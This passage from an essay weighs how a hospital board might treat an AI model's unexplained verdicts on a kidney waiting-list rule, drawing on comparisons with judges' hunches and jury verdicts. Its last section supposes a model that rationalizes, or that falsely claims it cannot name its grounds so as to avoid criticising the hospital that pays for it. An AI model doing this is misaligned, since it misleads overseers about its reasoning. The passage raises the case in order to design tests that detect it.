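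| Version of the repaired rule | Can she return to this list? | Does she keep her waiting time? | Answers calling it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | No | No | 93 |
| She can rejoin at the bottom | Yes | No | 89 |
| Another hospital's list credits her waiting time | No | Yes | 45 |
| She regains her old place | Yes | Yes | 38 |

In these invented results, letting her return lowers the count by only 4 or 7, while letting her keep her waiting time lowers it by 48 or 51. So the board's first guess was wrong, and the verdict depends mostly on the loss of waiting time.

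Staff should test this explanation on new cases. If it is right, the model should object more strongly when a patient has waited longer. Suppose they write down that prediction, then find that the model calls the rule wrong in 31 of 100 conversations when the patient has waited two weeks, 70 of 100 when the wait is a year, and 97 of 100 when it is six years.

The board now has an argument to consider. One patient loses two weeks of waiting time and another loses six years, although both missed two appointments. A member of the public can assess this argument without knowing that a model was involved. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's preliminary surveys, almost everyone agreed that time on the waiting list should affect who gets a kidney, so most people would probably accept that losing that time is serious.

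The argument may still fail. A surgeon could reply that the rule exists to protect organs, not to punish patients, and that an organ is equally wasted if its recipient has waited six years. Someone might answer that the hospital could suspend patients until they show they can attend, and let them keep their waiting time. The board can settle this as it would any other disagreement, and the model's opinion no longer matters much. If the members find the argument convincing, they can give it to patients as their own reason.

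The method has two limits. First, ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 versions of a rule and more than half a million pairs to compare, so staff have to choose the comparisons they expect to be most informative and may leave out the one that matters. Second, the effect of one feature can depend on others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of a patient with five or ten dependent children, which many people consider a reason to give her the kidney, but perhaps not if a court has convicted her of child abuse. As particularists would expect, a model that objects to the loss of waiting time under this rule might not object to it under another, for instance if patients had gained the time by lying about when they fell ill.

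### When to stop looking

Sometimes the comparisons show that a verdict deserves no weight. Suppose staff replace "removed from the list" with "moved off the list", and the count falls from 93 to 20. The verdict then depends on the word "removed", which gives nobody a reason to object to the rule. The board should disregard the verdict and be suspicious of the model's other objections to rules that use the same word.

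A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a month's fruitless search lowered the chance that the rule is wrong to about 41 percent. A second search, equally thorough and independent of the first, would lower it to about 12 percent, well below the 30 percent the board started with. In practice the second search would probably miss many of the same faults as the first, so the drop would be smaller.

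The board should set a time limit for the search before it begins. Otherwise members who dislike the rule can keep asking for more time until they find a fault, and they usually will, because almost every rule burdens somebody. To guard against this, the hospital could have the same people search a second rule that the model had cleared, without telling them which one it had flagged. If they found equally serious faults in both, the board would have learned very little from the flag.

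When the time runs out, the board should go by its own judgment of the rule and record that the model's objection remains unexplained. If a patient later complains about a problem nobody had considered, staff can check whether that problem also explains the model's objection.

### Delay without coercion

This procedure works only if the board may hold back a rule while it searches. One proposal is that an unexplained verdict may justify delay or review but may never by itself justify coercion. If the model has a good published record, that record could give patients an accessible reason for a pause of up to 30 days on any rule the model flags, even though the verdict itself gives them none.

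Similarly, American appeals courts sometimes issue an "administrative stay", which briefly keeps an order from taking effect while the judges consider whether to block it for longer. They often give little or no explanation for the stay, but they must still decide on the longer block.

The obvious objection is that delay also harms people. Suppose the waiting-list rule would remove 60 patients a year and prevent six failed transplants. A month's delay would let about five patients keep their places but lead to an average of half a failed transplant. The people who would otherwise have received those organs are as subject to the hospital's power as the people who would have lost their places, and they may never learn that the delay affected them. An indefinite delay would amount to dropping the rule because of an unexplained verdict.

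This objection is a good reason to limit the delay and to weigh its harm each time, but it does not defeat the proposal. A hospital that never accepted a delay could not review its rules at all, and it can often reduce the harm. For example, the board could bring the rule in immediately but record each removed patient's waiting time until the review ends, then restore that time if the rule turns out to be unjust. This would not help a patient who would have been offered an organ during the review, so the hospital would have to watch for such cases.

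More seriously, delay can itself be coercive. Suppose a psychiatric hospital is about to release a patient it has been holding against her will, and an AI judges the release wrong but cannot explain why. Postponing the release means detaining her for longer. The proposal should therefore allow an unexplained verdict to postpone a new use of power over someone, but not to prolong an existing one. Even this version does not settle the waiting-list case, where the hospital exercises power over patients whichever rule it follows and so has to compare the harms directly.

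A model's approval of a rule should also not shorten the review of that rule if the model cannot explain why the rule is acceptable. Otherwise, the people subject to the rule lose a protection without being given a reason.

Someone must also order the pause. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that when a person's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. On her view, leaving such a decision to an AI could be an injustice even if human experts agreed that the AI had decided correctly. Because her argument concerns who makes the decision, it leaves room for a model to advise, but it counts against software that automatically suspends a rule whenever the model flags it. If a pause could deprive someone of an organ, a named person at the hospital should order it and be prepared to defend it.

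### Hunches in court

Judges also reach conclusions before they can justify them. In his 1929 essay *The Judgment Intuitive*, the American federal judge Joseph Hutcheson admitted to deciding difficult cases by hunch. He would study all the material, brood over it and wait for a feeling about the right result. He produced the reasoning in his written opinion afterwards.

An opinion that a judge writes to justify a hunch may be a post-hoc rationalization, but it is still useful because other people can hold the court to it. The losing side can appeal against its reasoning, and later courts may have to apply the same reasoning to parties the judge would rather favour. Writing the opinion can also test the hunch. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning they cannot find an honest argument for the result they wanted, and then change the result.

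The hospital's model did not change its verdict when its reasons failed, so the board has to apply this test itself. The board can treat the verdict as Hutcheson treated his hunches, and try to write a letter explaining to a waiting patient why the hospital dropped the rule. If it cannot write that letter, it should keep the rule.

Juries are a harder case for the view that coercion always requires published reasons. In England and the United States, a criminal jury normally announces only "guilty" or "not guilty", and people go to prison as a result. If jurors don't have to explain their verdicts, it may seem unfair to require reasons for the judgments of a model with a better record.

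But a jury chooses between cases that other people have argued in public. The prosecution has to say what the defendant did and which law it broke, the defence can answer, and the judge tells the jurors what they must find before they can convict. A convicted person therefore knows the case against her, even though she may not know which witness the jurors believed. The European Court of Human Rights relied on considerations like these in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). It accepted that juries need not give reasons, but found the trial unfair because the questions put to the jury were too vague for the defendant to understand why he was convicted.

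Nobody has argued against the repaired waiting-list rule, so the model's verdict against it does not uphold anyone's argument. If two board members argued for and against the rule in public and the model then decided in favor of one of them, its verdict would be more like a jury's. It would still lack a jury's authority, which comes from the law and from the jurors' standing as fellow citizens.

### Training models to report unknown grounds

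Developers who train models on written principles could include a policy on unexplained verdicts, though some of the usual incentives would work against it. In the third laptop study, participants rated the AI's quality and trustworthiness highest when it gave good reasons, lower when it gave none and lowest when it gave absurd ones. If raters have similar preferences, their ratings will add to the incentive to rationalize that Kasat and colleagues describe.

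A model given a written instruction to admit ignorance might learn that "I cannot identify my grounds" is a safe answer, and give it even when it could name them. For example, a model asked to criticise the hospital that pays for it could use this answer to avoid giving its reasons. Developers would need to test the model on cases where they already know which feature changes its verdict, and reward the answer only when the tests support it. In half of those cases, the model should be able to name the feature, and it should lose credit for claiming that it can't.
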